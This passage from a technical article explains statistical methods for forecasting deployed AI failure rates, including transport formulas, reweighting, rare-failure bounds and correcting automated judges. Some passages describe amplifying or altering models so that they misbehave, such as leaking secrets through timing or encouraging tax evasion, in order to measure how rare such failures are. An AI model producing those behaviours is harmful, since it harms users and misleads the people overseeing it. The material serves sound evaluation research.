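*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) works out the general version. Within each group, the probability of every outcome in the target must lie between 1/Λ and Λ times its probability in the source, and Λ = 1 is the ordinary transport assumption. The limit applies to successes as well as failures. With Λ = 2, a group that fails 50% of the time in the test must succeed at least 25% of the time in the target, so it can fail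 at most 75% of the time. The limit on successes lowers the maximum failure rate only for groups that fail more than a third of the time in the test, so it doesn't affect the table.

The data don't determine Λ. Asiaee and colleagues suggest gauging it by comparing recorded groups to see how much a known characteristic changes the outcome. In the same example, leaving out user type made the failure rate on specialist tasks differ by a factor of exactly 2 between test and target. With Λ = 2, the 3.15% estimate that adjusted only for task becomes a range of about 1.6% to 6.3%, which includes the correct 5.55%. A factor of 2 is therefore about enough to cover one omission as serious as user type, but not two that push the rate in the same direction.

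Evaluators can also calculate how large the factor would have to be to change a decision. If the firm will accept a failure rate of up to 8%, its decision stays the same as long as the groups' rates are no more than 8 / 5.55 ≈ 1.44 times as high as in the test. People who know the clients may find it easier to judge whether a factor above 1.44 is plausible than to choose Λ in advance.

Asiaee and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated trials in which the transport assumption was false. With Λ = 1, the result almost never equaled the true effect. The range contained the true effect in 98% of trials with Λ = 1.4 and in all of them with Λ = 2, but the second range was twice as wide. Ordinary confidence intervals became less reliable as the trial grew, because they narrowed around the wrong number.

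Another method uses differences instead of ratios. In *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019), the analyst specifies how far the source result for each group might be from the target's and corrects for it. If novices' specialist requests fail 3 percentage points more often at the firm than in the test, the estimate rises by 0.35 × 3 points, to 6.6%. Experts need to judge only the total size of the error, not name every unmeasured variable behind it. The paper recommends repeating the calculation with several bias functions, and notes that some readers will dislike a range. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) uses the analyst's judgment to give the size of the bias a probability distribution, so that the final uncertainty includes uncertainty about the bias.

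### Combining several sources

Two sources can be enough when neither is enough alone. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, give the example of a drug that affects survival only through a biomarker. One source has a selection node at survival, so researchers can use it only to learn how the drug changes the biomarker. The other has a selection node at the biomarker, so they can use it only to learn how the biomarker affects survival. With a and b for the two sources, the formula is

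P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P^a(z | do(x)) P^b(y | do(z)).

This could resolve the uncertainty about clarifying questions. Suppose the developer gives a second accounting firm early access to the new model. That firm counts an answer as a failure only if it costs a client money, so its failure rate is no use to the first firm. But its logs show how clients respond. If they send incomplete messages after 30% of clarifying questions and 10% of ordinary replies, 20% of all messages are incomplete. Combining this with the failure rates from the laboratory test gives

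0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4.0%.

The calculation assumes that the two firms' clients respond to the model the same way. A second laboratory test with contractors would have added nothing, because it would have had the same selection node as the first.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar combination, in which one source provides only records and the other provides experiments that nobody can run in the target. When several sources still don't determine the answer, the method in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calculates bounds from each source and keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. But sensitivity analysis becomes harder with more sources. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) notes that the analyst can't choose each study's bias function separately, because the functions must be consistent with one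 another.

### A small sample from the target

The most direct remedy is to let a few clients use the new model. Suppose the firm randomly selects clients for 200 chats, and about 100 of the chats open with a clarifying question from the model. If clients give an incomplete answer in 40 of those 100 chats, the share is 40%, give or take 10 percentage points. Combining this share with the laboratory failure rates gives an estimated failure rate of 4.5%, with a range of roughly 4% to 5% if the other numbers are already known precisely from larger samples.

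The firm could also ignore the laboratory and count failures in the 200 chats. It would expect about nine, a count consistent with any failure rate from about 2% to 8%. Estimating only the missing part of the formula is much more precise, because incomplete messages are far more common than failures. But the direct count doesn't depend on the diagram. If the firm found 25 failures, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, and the evaluator would have to look for a selection node that the diagram left out.

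## What if failures are rare or the test misses much of the target's use?

An evaluator can use the right transport formula and still get an estimate too imprecise to be useful. In the earlier example with two tasks and two types of user, most of the target's 5.55% failure rate came from specialist requests by novices, but a test of 1,000 requests contained only 20 of them. With a 12% failure rate in that group, the evaluator would expect two or three failures, and one more or fewer would change the estimate for the target by 1.75 percentage points. The 95% range for the target's failure rate is about 0.5% to 10.6%.

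### Three estimators

Stratified averaging is the method used so far. If group z has n_z tests and f_z failures, the estimate is

Σ_z P*(z) f_z / n_z.

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the correct value as data accumulate. This one is consistent if z is s-admissible, the target shares are correct, and the number of tests grows in every group that occurs in the target.

Groups soon run out of tests when z has many features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 groups, more than one for each of the 1,000 tests. The evaluator can then fit an outcome model g(z), such as a logistic regression, that predicts the probability of failure from the features, and average its predictions over N requests sampled from the target:

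(1/N) Σ_j g(z_j).

This is consistent if g has the correct form.

Importance weighting models the mix of requests instead. Each test gets the weight w(z) = P*(z) / P(z), and the estimate is

Σ_i w(z_i) Y_i / Σ_i w(z_i).

The weighted estimate is consistent if the weights are correct, regardless of what makes the model fail. When z has only a few categories and P(z) is set to each category's share of the test, it equals the stratified average.

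A doubly robust estimator uses both models:

(1/N) Σ_j g(z_j) + Σ_i w(z_i) (Y_i − g(z_i)) / Σ_i w(z_i).

The first term is the outcome model's prediction for the target. The second is the average gap between the test results and the model's predictions, weighted to match the target. If g is right, the gaps average out to zero under any weights. If the weights are right, the second term equals the outcome model's average error in the target and cancels it. The estimator is therefore consistent when either the outcome model or the weights are correct. The table applies it to the example, ignoring chance variation.

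| Outcome model uses | Weights use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Task and user type | Task and user type | 5.55% |
| Task only | Task and user type | 3.15% + 2.40% = 5.55% |
| Task and user type | Task only | 5.55% |
| Task only | Task only | 3.15% |

In the last row, both models leave out user type, and the estimator is no better than reweighting by task. Having two models doesn't help if both need a variable that nobody recorded.

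Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) compared these estimators on simulated medical trials in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*. In trials with about 200 participants, the normalized weighting estimator above had 15 times the variance of the outcome model, a version that does not divide by the sum of the weights had 58 times, and the doubly robust estimators had two to three times. Every model in the simulation had the correct form, which favors the outcome model. Dahabreh and colleagues also warn that when the outcome model is wrong and the weights vary greatly, a doubly robust estimate can be worse than the outcome model alone.

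Outcome models will also give a prediction even for a group with no tests, by extrapolating from the other groups, and the evaluator may not notice. But with importance weighting, thin data produce conspicuously large weights.

### How many tests is a reweighted test worth?

Suppose an evaluator runs 6,000 tests and sees no failures. Only 300 of the tests, or 5%, ask the model about a long document, but such requests make up 60% of the target's use. The weights are

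- 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 for long documents, and
- 0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.42 for everything else.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tests that would give the same precision. The usual formula, which *AI Measurement Science* recommends as a check on reweighted results, is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 6,000² / (300 × 12² + 5,700 × 0.42²) ≈ 814.

If the weights were equal, this would be 6,000.

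The effective sample size formula accounts for the weights but not for how failures are distributed across groups. In the example with 1,000 tests, it gives 152, which implies a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The actual standard error is 2.6 points, because the group with the largest weight also fails most often.

### No failures in 6,000 tests

A model with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This probability falls to 5% when np is 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. With 6,000 tests, the bound for the population they were drawn from is 3 / 6,000 = 0.05%.

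The bound for the target is much higher. The evaluator has only 300 tests with long documents, so the failure rate on them could be as high as 3 / 300 = 1%. Long documents are 60% of the target's use, so the overall rate could be

0.60 × 1% = 0.6%.

The upper bound on the target failure rate is the usual bound of 3/n multiplied by the largest weight, 12. The worst case puts all the failures in the group with the largest weight, because failures there add the most to the target rate for a given chance that the test misses them. In a million uses, the target could have up to 6,000 failures, compared with at most 500 under the source bound.

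Dividing 3 by the effective sample size gives 0.37%, which is too low. If a model had that failure rate in the target and failed only on long documents, it would pass all 6,000 tests about 16% of the time, not 5%.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they estimate the prevalence of a rare disease from a weighted sample. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) recommends an interval based on the gamma distribution. When a survey finds no cases, the interval's upper limit depends only on the largest ratio of population share to number of people tested. Here that ratio is 0.60 / 300, and the one-sided 95% limit is again 0.6%. The method also works when there are a few failures. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) uses it for rare driving events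 because the normal approximation can give a lower limit below zero.

### Estimating weights with a classifier

The long-document example has two categories with known shares. When the summary has many features, the evaluator can estimate the weights by mixing n test prompts with N target prompts and training a classifier to tell them apart. If c(z) is the classifier's probability that a prompt with features z came from the target, the weight is

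w(z) = [c(z) / (1 − c(z))] × (n / N).

With equal numbers of test and target prompts, a prompt that the classifier gives a 90% chance of coming from the target has a weight of 9. The weight is 49 at 98% and 99 at 99%, so a small error in a high probability can double the weight.

The weights also depend on which features the classifier uses. A classifier with access to the full text might separate the two sets almost perfectly because the test prompts have better punctuation. The weights would then be enormous even if punctuation had no effect on failure. Leaving punctuation out solves this problem, but it biases the estimate if punctuation does affect failure. An evaluator should therefore use the diagram to decide which features are necessary before looking at the size of the weights.

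A common remedy for large weights is clipping, which replaces every weight above some maximum with that maximum. Suppose the model in the example fails on 1% of long documents and 0.1% of other requests, so the target rate is 0.64%. Clipping the weight of 12 to 4 raises the effective sample size from 814 to about 2,230. But the estimate now converges to 0.40%, because the clipped weights correspond to a population in which only a third of requests involve long documents. If failures are more common where the weights are large, as they are here, clipping underestimates the target failure rate.

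### Choosing better tests

Changing the tests is usually better. Another 6,000 tests with the old mix, if none failed, would lower the target bound from 0.6% to 0.3%. Adding 1,500 tests with long documents instead would lower it to 0.1%, since 0.60 × 3 / 1,800 = 0.1%. An evaluator starting again could get a target bound of 0.05%, the same as for the source, by running 3,600 tests with long documents and 2,400 without.

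When the evaluator has a rough idea of each group's failure rate r_z, the most precise allocation gives each group a number of tests proportional to

P*(z) √(r_z (1 − r_z)).

In the example with 1,000 tests, this gives 56% of them to specialist requests from novices, instead of 2%. The standard error falls from 2.6 points to 0.64. Matching the target's mix does nearly as well, with a standard error of 0.71 points, and doesn't require guessing the failure rates in advance.

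A public benchmark has many targets, so it can't match them all. If each of k groups gets the same number of tests, no target will have a weight above k. With ten groups and no failures in n tests, the bound for any target that uses only those groups is at most ten times 3/n. *FailureScope* (2026) compared equal and proportional allocation for finding a model's weaknesses across clusters of tasks. Proportional allocation worked better with 25 tests or fewer, when equal allocation left about one test per cluster. With 100 or more, equal allocation did slightly better because small clusters got enough tests.

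Evaluators who want to find failures as well as count them may choose tests that look likely to fail. They can correct for this selection afterwards, as in the example of the designer who kept one easy prompt in ten. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study of models for code, does this with the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines this approach with grouping, sampling suspicious items more heavily within each group. The groups limit the effect of poor calibration in the scores that mark items as suspicious.

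### Measuring very rare failures

Even with the best allocation of tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n when n tests produce no failures. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. Several recent methods need far fewer tests, but each makes an extra assumption.

One approach relies on failures clustering on a few inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, about 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b-low came when a certain fraction was 2/7. The method samples inputs over several rounds and shifts toward values that have caused failures. Each test drawn from the final sampling distribution Q gets the weight P(x) / Q(x), where P is the original distribution.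 Q must give some chance to every input that can cause a failure, or the estimate will be too low. Kim and colleagues therefore draw a share λ of the tests from P, which also keeps every weight below 1/λ. To estimate the failure rate in a different target, an evaluator would replace P with the target's distribution P*, both in the weights and when drawing the share λ of tests.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling to reach the same precision when failure meant a wrong majority vote over 16 answers. With 4 answers per vote, this advantage almost disappeared because random mistakes are spread over many inputs. In most cases in the study, the method needed 2 to 20 times fewer tests. Chatbots usually answer once, so evaluators of deployed products should expect a smaller advantage.

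Other methods deal with a failure that is rare on every attempt at the same prompt. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a base model and a version fine-tuned to behave more safely. They compare the probabilities that the two models give each next word, then reverse the effect of fine-tuning and continue past the base model until failures are common. In their main example, the safe behavior is comparing two secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts with the fine-tuned model typically produced no failures, but the amplified model failed 124 times in 1,024. The method uses the word probabilities in those failures to estimate how fast the failure rate changes with the amount of amplification, so it can extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model.

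Reichherzer and colleagues measured the rates directly, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three. The method estimated rates near one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labeled replies. It requires the full word probabilities from both models, which outside evaluators of commercial products rarely have. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead makes an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, then reweights that version's replies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model and devotes more of the testing budget to partly written replies that seem headed for failure.

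All three can help estimate the first factor in the transport formula, P(Y=1 | do(m), w), but the evaluator still needs to know the target's mix of inputs.

The number of uses also matters when a single failure would be serious. If use i fails with probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ⋯ (1 − p_n).

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk of rare failures from small tests. They measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behavior, take the ten highest probabilities, and fit a line showing how the highest values grow with the number of queries. They extend the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten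 of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all misuse settings, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so their forecast applies to a larger deployment but not to one with a different mix of queries. To forecast failures at the accounting firm, the evaluator would have to start with a sample of the firm's own requests.

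### When some of the target's use was never tested

Overlap means that every kind of use found in the target also occurs in the source test, so P(z) > 0 whenever P*(z) > 0. Without overlap, some group in the target has no tests, so its failure rate is 0/0 and its weight is infinite.

Overlap is necessary only for the variables in the adjustment set. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that recruited only in certain places. Its results can still apply elsewhere if location makes no difference to the outcome once the other variables are fixed. Likewise, results from a test in English can apply to requests in Spanish, but only if the model fails equally often in both languages on otherwise similar requests. More detailed categories make s-admissibility more plausible but overlap less likely, and the extreme case is to treat each full input as its own category.

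Let q be the share of target use that the test didn't cover, and let r be the failure rate on the rest of the target's use. The model could fail never or always on the untested part, so

(1 − q) r ≤ target failure rate ≤ (1 − q) r + q.

If the failure rate on the kinds of use the test covers is r = 0.1%, and the test misses q = 2% of the target's use, the target's failure rate is between 0.098% and 2.098%. The gap between these limits is always q, so running more tests on the kinds of use already covered doesn't narrow it. Narrowing it requires new kinds of test or an assumption about the untested part.

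| Assumed failure rate on untested use | Failure rate in the target |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.098% |
| 1%, ten times the tested rate | 0.118% |
| 10% | 0.298% |
| 100% | 2.098% |

If the firm can accept a failure rate of 0.2%, it needs to believe that the model fails on at most about 5% of untested uses.

### Why is the untested share hard to know?

An evaluator with a sample of target requests can estimate q by counting the requests that match no category in the test. If all 1,000 requests in a sample match a category, q could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the value of r in the example. Showing with 95% confidence that q is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 target requests, all in categories that the test covered.

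This is feasible for the accounting firm, which can list the kinds of tax question it handles. A general-purpose assistant has no such list, and people will use a more capable model in ways that don't appear in its predecessor's logs. Whether a use counts as tested also depends on how the evaluator draws the categories. A request to repair a 40-year-old banking program counts as tested if the category is "programming", but may not if each programming language is its own category.

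Studies of benchmark coverage show that the gaps can be large, though they don't measure q. *TerminalWorld* (2026) compares 1,530 tasks based on real command-line work with the 241 distinct tasks in Terminal-Bench, a popular test for coding agents. Terminal-Bench contains very little on some everyday jobs, including managing cloud servers and running the automated systems that build and release software. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) ranks languages by the number of AI models available for them, and the chance that a language has even one benchmark falls below 50% by rank 196. To estimate q from these gaps, an evaluator would have to know what share of a product's requests involve those jobs or languages that lack benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) measures how much of a company's written policy a test of customer-service agents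 covers, but a test could cover every rule and still leave out much of what customers ask.

A test can also cover the right requests but record the wrong outcome. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, simulated a benchmark that measured some properties of each candidate but not the one that mattered in deployment. Prediction intervals based on the benchmark contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the measured properties, but 10.07% of the time for the unmeasured one. These percentages describe the accuracy of the intervals, not the share of use that a test covers. The same problem applies to failure rates, since a test that records only wrong answers provides little evidence of how often an agent deletes files.

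Mansouri and Arai propose acting on benchmark results only where they settle the decision, and measuring the missing property everywhere else. In a toxicology dataset, this cut wrong decisions from 1.19% to 0.027%. But the existing results settled only 0.66% of cases, so nearly all the improvement came from measuring the missing property.

A firm that can't test every kind of use can restrict what the model handles. Suppose the product detects 90% of requests of untested kinds and passes them to a human. The untested kinds then make up about 0.2% of the requests the model answers, instead of 2%, and the upper limit on its failure rate falls from 2.1% to about 0.3%.

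## What if an automated judge records the failures?

The calculations so far assumed that the evaluator recognizes every failure. Reading 300,000 replies by hand is impractical, so evaluators usually have a judge, most often another language model, label them. The recorded failure rate then depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the tested model's.

### Adding the judge to the diagram

Let Y be the true failure, as a careful expert would label it, and let L be the judge's label, which is 1 when the judge flags the reply. The judge reads the input and the reply, so the diagram gains two arrows:

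W → L ← R.

L needs a selection node if the judge might work differently in the target. The accounting firm might use a newer judge model, give it different instructions, or withhold client files from it for privacy. This node doesn't affect the true rate, because no open path connects it to Y. But the arrow S → L is direct, so no adjustment can block it. The recorded rate can therefore differ between the test and the firm even when the inputs, the replies and the true failures are the same.

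A judge that is an ordinary program can have this problem too. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found it in τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents edit a database. To score an agent, the benchmark's scoring program runs a correct solution in the same database and never restores what the agent left there. The benchmark's own software reads the score before this causes an error, but Chen's software scored each session again after it ended, when the database already held the correct solution. It recorded a success rate of 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%, so the true failure rate was about six times the recorded one. The correction also changed which agent ranked first.

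### More false flags from the same judge

Suppose the failure is that the tax model encourages a client to evade tax, which happens in 0.1% of replies. The judge catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good replies. The recorded rate is

0.1% × 0.9 + 99.9% × 0.005 = 0.59%.

About 85% of the flags are wrong. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies at the firm, it records a failure rate of 1.09% there, although the model behaves as before.

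This can happen without a selection node at L. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.4% of good answers to routine questions and 1.4% of good answers to unusual ones, perhaps because legal tax planning can look like evasion. Routine questions make up 90% of the test and 40% of the firm's questions, so the overall rate of wrong flags is 0.5% in the test and 1% at the firm. The judge treats each input and reply the same way in both places, but its overall error rate changes because, like a failure rate, it is an average over the mix of questions.

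In this case the evaluator could reweight the recorded rates by question type and correctly predict that the judge will record a 1.09% failure rate at the firm, but the true failure rate is still 0.1%.

| True failure rate | Good replies wrongly flagged | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.59% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.09% |
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.68% |
| 0.21% | 0.4% | 0.59% |

When failures are rare, most recorded failures are false flags. Doubling the true failure rate raises the recorded rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a slightly more lenient judge can cancel that increase.

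### Correcting the recorded rate

Let p be the true failure rate, c the share of failures that the judge catches, and b the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. Then

recorded rate = c p + b (1 − p), so p = (recorded rate − b) / (c − b).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, estimating c and b from replies that people have also labeled. With the firm's own values of c and b, the formula turns the firm's 1.09% into the true rate of 0.1%, but with the test's values it gives 0.66%, more than six times the true rate.

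Lee and colleagues point out that the formula needs only c and b to be the same in both populations, so the true failure rate may differ, which some other corrections don't allow. In the test, about 15% of flagged replies are real failures. If the true rate at another firm is 1% and the judge has the same c and b as in the test, it records a failure rate of 1.4% there, and 65% of the replies it flags are real failures. An evaluator who assumed that only 15% of them were real would estimate a failure rate of about 0.2%.

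The formula is imprecise when failures are rare. If people check 10,000 good replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged 50, then b is 0.5%, give or take 0.14 percentage points. Even if everything else is known exactly, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.26%. Counting the failures among 10,000 replies labeled by people would give a narrower range, about 0.04% to 0.16%. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on a different task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and found that none was accurate enough for the correction to beat a direct count of the same number of human labels.

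For rare failures, it is better to have people check the flagged replies in the target. Among 100,000 replies at the firm, the judge would flag about 1,089, of which about 90 would be real failures. Dividing 90 by 0.9 gives 100 failures, or 0.1%. This calculation doesn't use b, so false flags take up reviewers' time but don't bias the estimate, though it still depends on c. If the judge catches only 45% of failures at the firm, the true rate is twice the estimate. Checking c at the firm is hard because the missed failures are scattered among almost 99,000 unflagged replies.

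### Can the same correction serve two models?

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates on one model's replies and reuse them for another's. This is also a transport problem, because the second model writes different replies, which the judge may misclassify more often. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they borrow a test's error rates from another study. Ross, Cole and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging External Validation Data*, note that researchers may first have to adjust for differences between the two samples.

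*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reuse can go badly wrong. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from an exam benchmark, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For one judge, c − b was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

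| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected separately for each model, by a different method | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the raw error worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so the result would have looked like strong evidence that Qwen was better. The formula divides by c − b, which magnifies any mismatch when the judge is poor. Fiedler recommends reporting c − b for each model and the difference between them, but these checks can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' quality did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

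### Causal Judge Evaluation

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose testing whether a judge's calibration carries over before relying on it. In their causal graph, the reply affects both the judge's score and a more trustworthy reference label. Dashed arrows mark where the relation between score and reference label might change with the model configuration or the environment. They connect these arrows to selection nodes and say the calibration carries over if no such node points at the reference label once the prompt, reply and score are fixed. In the diagram above, the definition of a failure stays the same, so the node points at the judge's label instead. A node in either position can change the relation between score and reference label.

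The method has four steps:

1. A cheap judge scores every reply, and a reference labeler also labels a small share of one configuration's replies.
2. The evaluator fits a function f that predicts the reference label from the judge's score and, optionally, the length of the reply, because judges often favor long replies.
3. For a new configuration, the judge scores fresh replies, and the average of f is the estimate.
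4. The evaluator collects about 50 to 200 reference labels for the new configuration and tests whether the mean residual is zero:

E*[Y − f] = 0.

Here Y is the reference label. The mean residual is the difference between the true average and the average of f, so the test measures the error from using the average of f to estimate the true average.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. They sent each prompt to five configurations, which they call policies: a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and one set up to give bad replies. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano. The labels were quality scores from 0 to 1, not failures.

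The calibration fitted to the first configuration passed the test for the next three. It failed for the configuration that wrote deliberately bad replies, where the mean residual was −0.31, so the calibrated scores overstated quality by almost a third of the scale. The recommended response is to recalibrate on that configuration's own replies or to report no average for it.

They also checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true average.

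| How they calculated the interval | Intervals containing the true average |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, treating f as exact | 15% to 52% |
| Calibrated scores, allowing for error in f | 70% to 89% |
| The same, with a bias correction and repeated refitting of f | 93% to 99% |

These figures leave out the configuration that failed the test, so they show how the intervals perform when calibration carries over. The raw scores still ranked 91% of configuration pairs correctly. A judge can therefore be good enough for choosing between models even if its scores are useless for estimating how often one of them fails.

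The reference labels came from GPT-5. The experiment shows that an evaluator can correct a cheap model's scores to match an expensive model's, but if both models overrate the same confident wrong answer, the residuals won't show the error. Landesberg and Narayan say that in practice the reference labels would usually come from human raters or business outcomes.

The test also works poorly for rare failures. With a true rate of 0.1%, 200 reference labels would usually contain no failures. Even if the rate rose to 1%, they would contain none 13% of the time. The judge's mean error can also be zero because its errors cancel, for example if it is too harsh on novices' conversations and too lenient on experts'.

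Continuous scores carry more information than flags. In a separate comparison, calibrated scores gave intervals about a ninth as wide as those from the Rogan–Gladen formula. But f is fitted to give the probability of a good label at each score, which depends on how common good labels are in the calibration data. When Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of positive labels in those data from about 50% to 30% or 70%, the calibrated estimates were off by 14 percentage points, while the formula's error stayed below one point. An evaluator who oversamples known failures to get enough of them in a calibration set would run into this problem.

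### Reweighting old replies

An evaluator can try to avoid running the new model by reweighting logged replies from an old one. Each reply's weight is the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would. Landesberg and Narayan found that the raw weights were so uneven that effective sample sizes fell below 1% of the data for the three configurations that differed from the original. A smoothing step raised these to between 82% and 95%, but the estimates still put only 47% of pairs of configurations in the right order, slightly worse than guessing. Scoring fresh replies with the length-adjusted calibration ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

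One reason is that the old model seldom wrote the kind of reply that the new one would. Only 19% to 49% of the logged replies fell in the range typical of the new configuration. The probabilities were also unreliable. The copy of the original model with a new seed should have had an effective sample size of 100% before smoothing, but had 26%. A high effective sample size after smoothing only means that the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate mostly reproduces the old model's average.

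In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) saw the same pattern when they moved judges' confidence scores between eight kinds of task, such as mathematics and summarization. A classifier could usually separate the texts of two tasks perfectly, so the tasks had almost no overlap. Yet after clipping, the typical effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, and reweighting changed nothing.

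They also prove that labeled data from the source and unlabeled data from the target cannot guarantee a calibrated judge. In their proof, every target reply looks identical to the judge, but 25% of the replies are correct in one possible world and 75% are correct in another. Any single confidence score is therefore wrong by at least 25 points in one of the two.

Afrin and Shihab found that a few labels from the target helped. Platt scaling, a common correction, made the judge's probabilities worse in 34% of transfers when they fitted it to the source task, but in 12% when they fitted it to 16 labels from the target. For temperature scaling, a simpler correction with one parameter, the figures were 13% and 9%. The main experiments used small judges, with at most 7 billion parameters, and only 24 test items per transfer. Sixteen labels would be far too few for a failure that happens once in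 a thousand replies.

### Unrepresentative raters and simulated ones

Human labels can also be biased if the people who supply them differ from those in the target population. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines such labels with persona ratings, which come from a language model instructed to rate as a person of a certain age, race or education would.

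For example, suppose younger raters call 2% of replies harmful and older raters call 6% harmful. Of the paid raters, 80% are younger, but the target population is split evenly between the two groups, so the correct rate is 4%. The personas are too lenient, calling 1% of replies harmful when they stand in for younger raters and 4% when they stand in for older ones.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
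| Average the human ratings | 2.8% |
| Average the personas over the target population | 2.5% |
| Add the average gap between humans and personas among the paid raters | 2.5% + 1.2% = 3.7% |
| Weight that gap to match the target population | 2.5% + 1.5% = 4.0% |

The last row has the form of the doubly robust estimator from the previous section. In the full method, the outcome model predicts a human rating from the rater's traits, the content and the persona's rating. The weights also correct for raters who drop out, for instance because the content upsets them. If the weights are right, poor persona ratings make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

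Guerdan and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded traits rate the same content alike in both populations. In other words, they assume that the recorded traits and the content are s-admissible for the rating. This is false if, for example, politics affects the ratings and nobody recorded it.

They tested the method on three datasets while varying the mix of raters and content, the dropout rate and the quality of the personas. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average.

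| Method | Fully synthetic | PRISM (helpfulness) | DICES (harmfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Best earlier method for combining them | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, two separate weighting models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The fourth method estimates how common each kind of rating is in the target and how likely a rater is to finish, then divides the first estimate by the second to get a weight. Small errors in the second estimate produce large errors in the weight, especially for text. Learning the weight in one step avoids the division.

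Only DICES used ratings from real people. GPT-5 produced the "human" ratings for PRISM, and most of the persona ratings for both datasets were made by adding noise to the ratings treated as human. Guerdan and colleagues also tried persona ratings generated by language models on DICES. GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.43 and GPT-4o mini's at 0.23, both below the 0.6 used in many of the simulations. The intervals were more reliable with GPT-5, and the doubly robust method did better than the best earlier method with every model they tried.

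## How well have forecasts of deployed failure rates held up?

The most direct published test of such forecasts comes from an AI developer. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers forecast how often new models would fail in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release. They call the method deployment simulation:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep everything that came before each message.
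2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a judge, GPT-5 Thinking, label the reply for each kind of failure. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, have the same judge label the new model's real replies.

Because one judge labels both sets of replies, the study tests forecasts of recorded failure rates, which may differ from the true ones.

### Scale, exclusions and blinding

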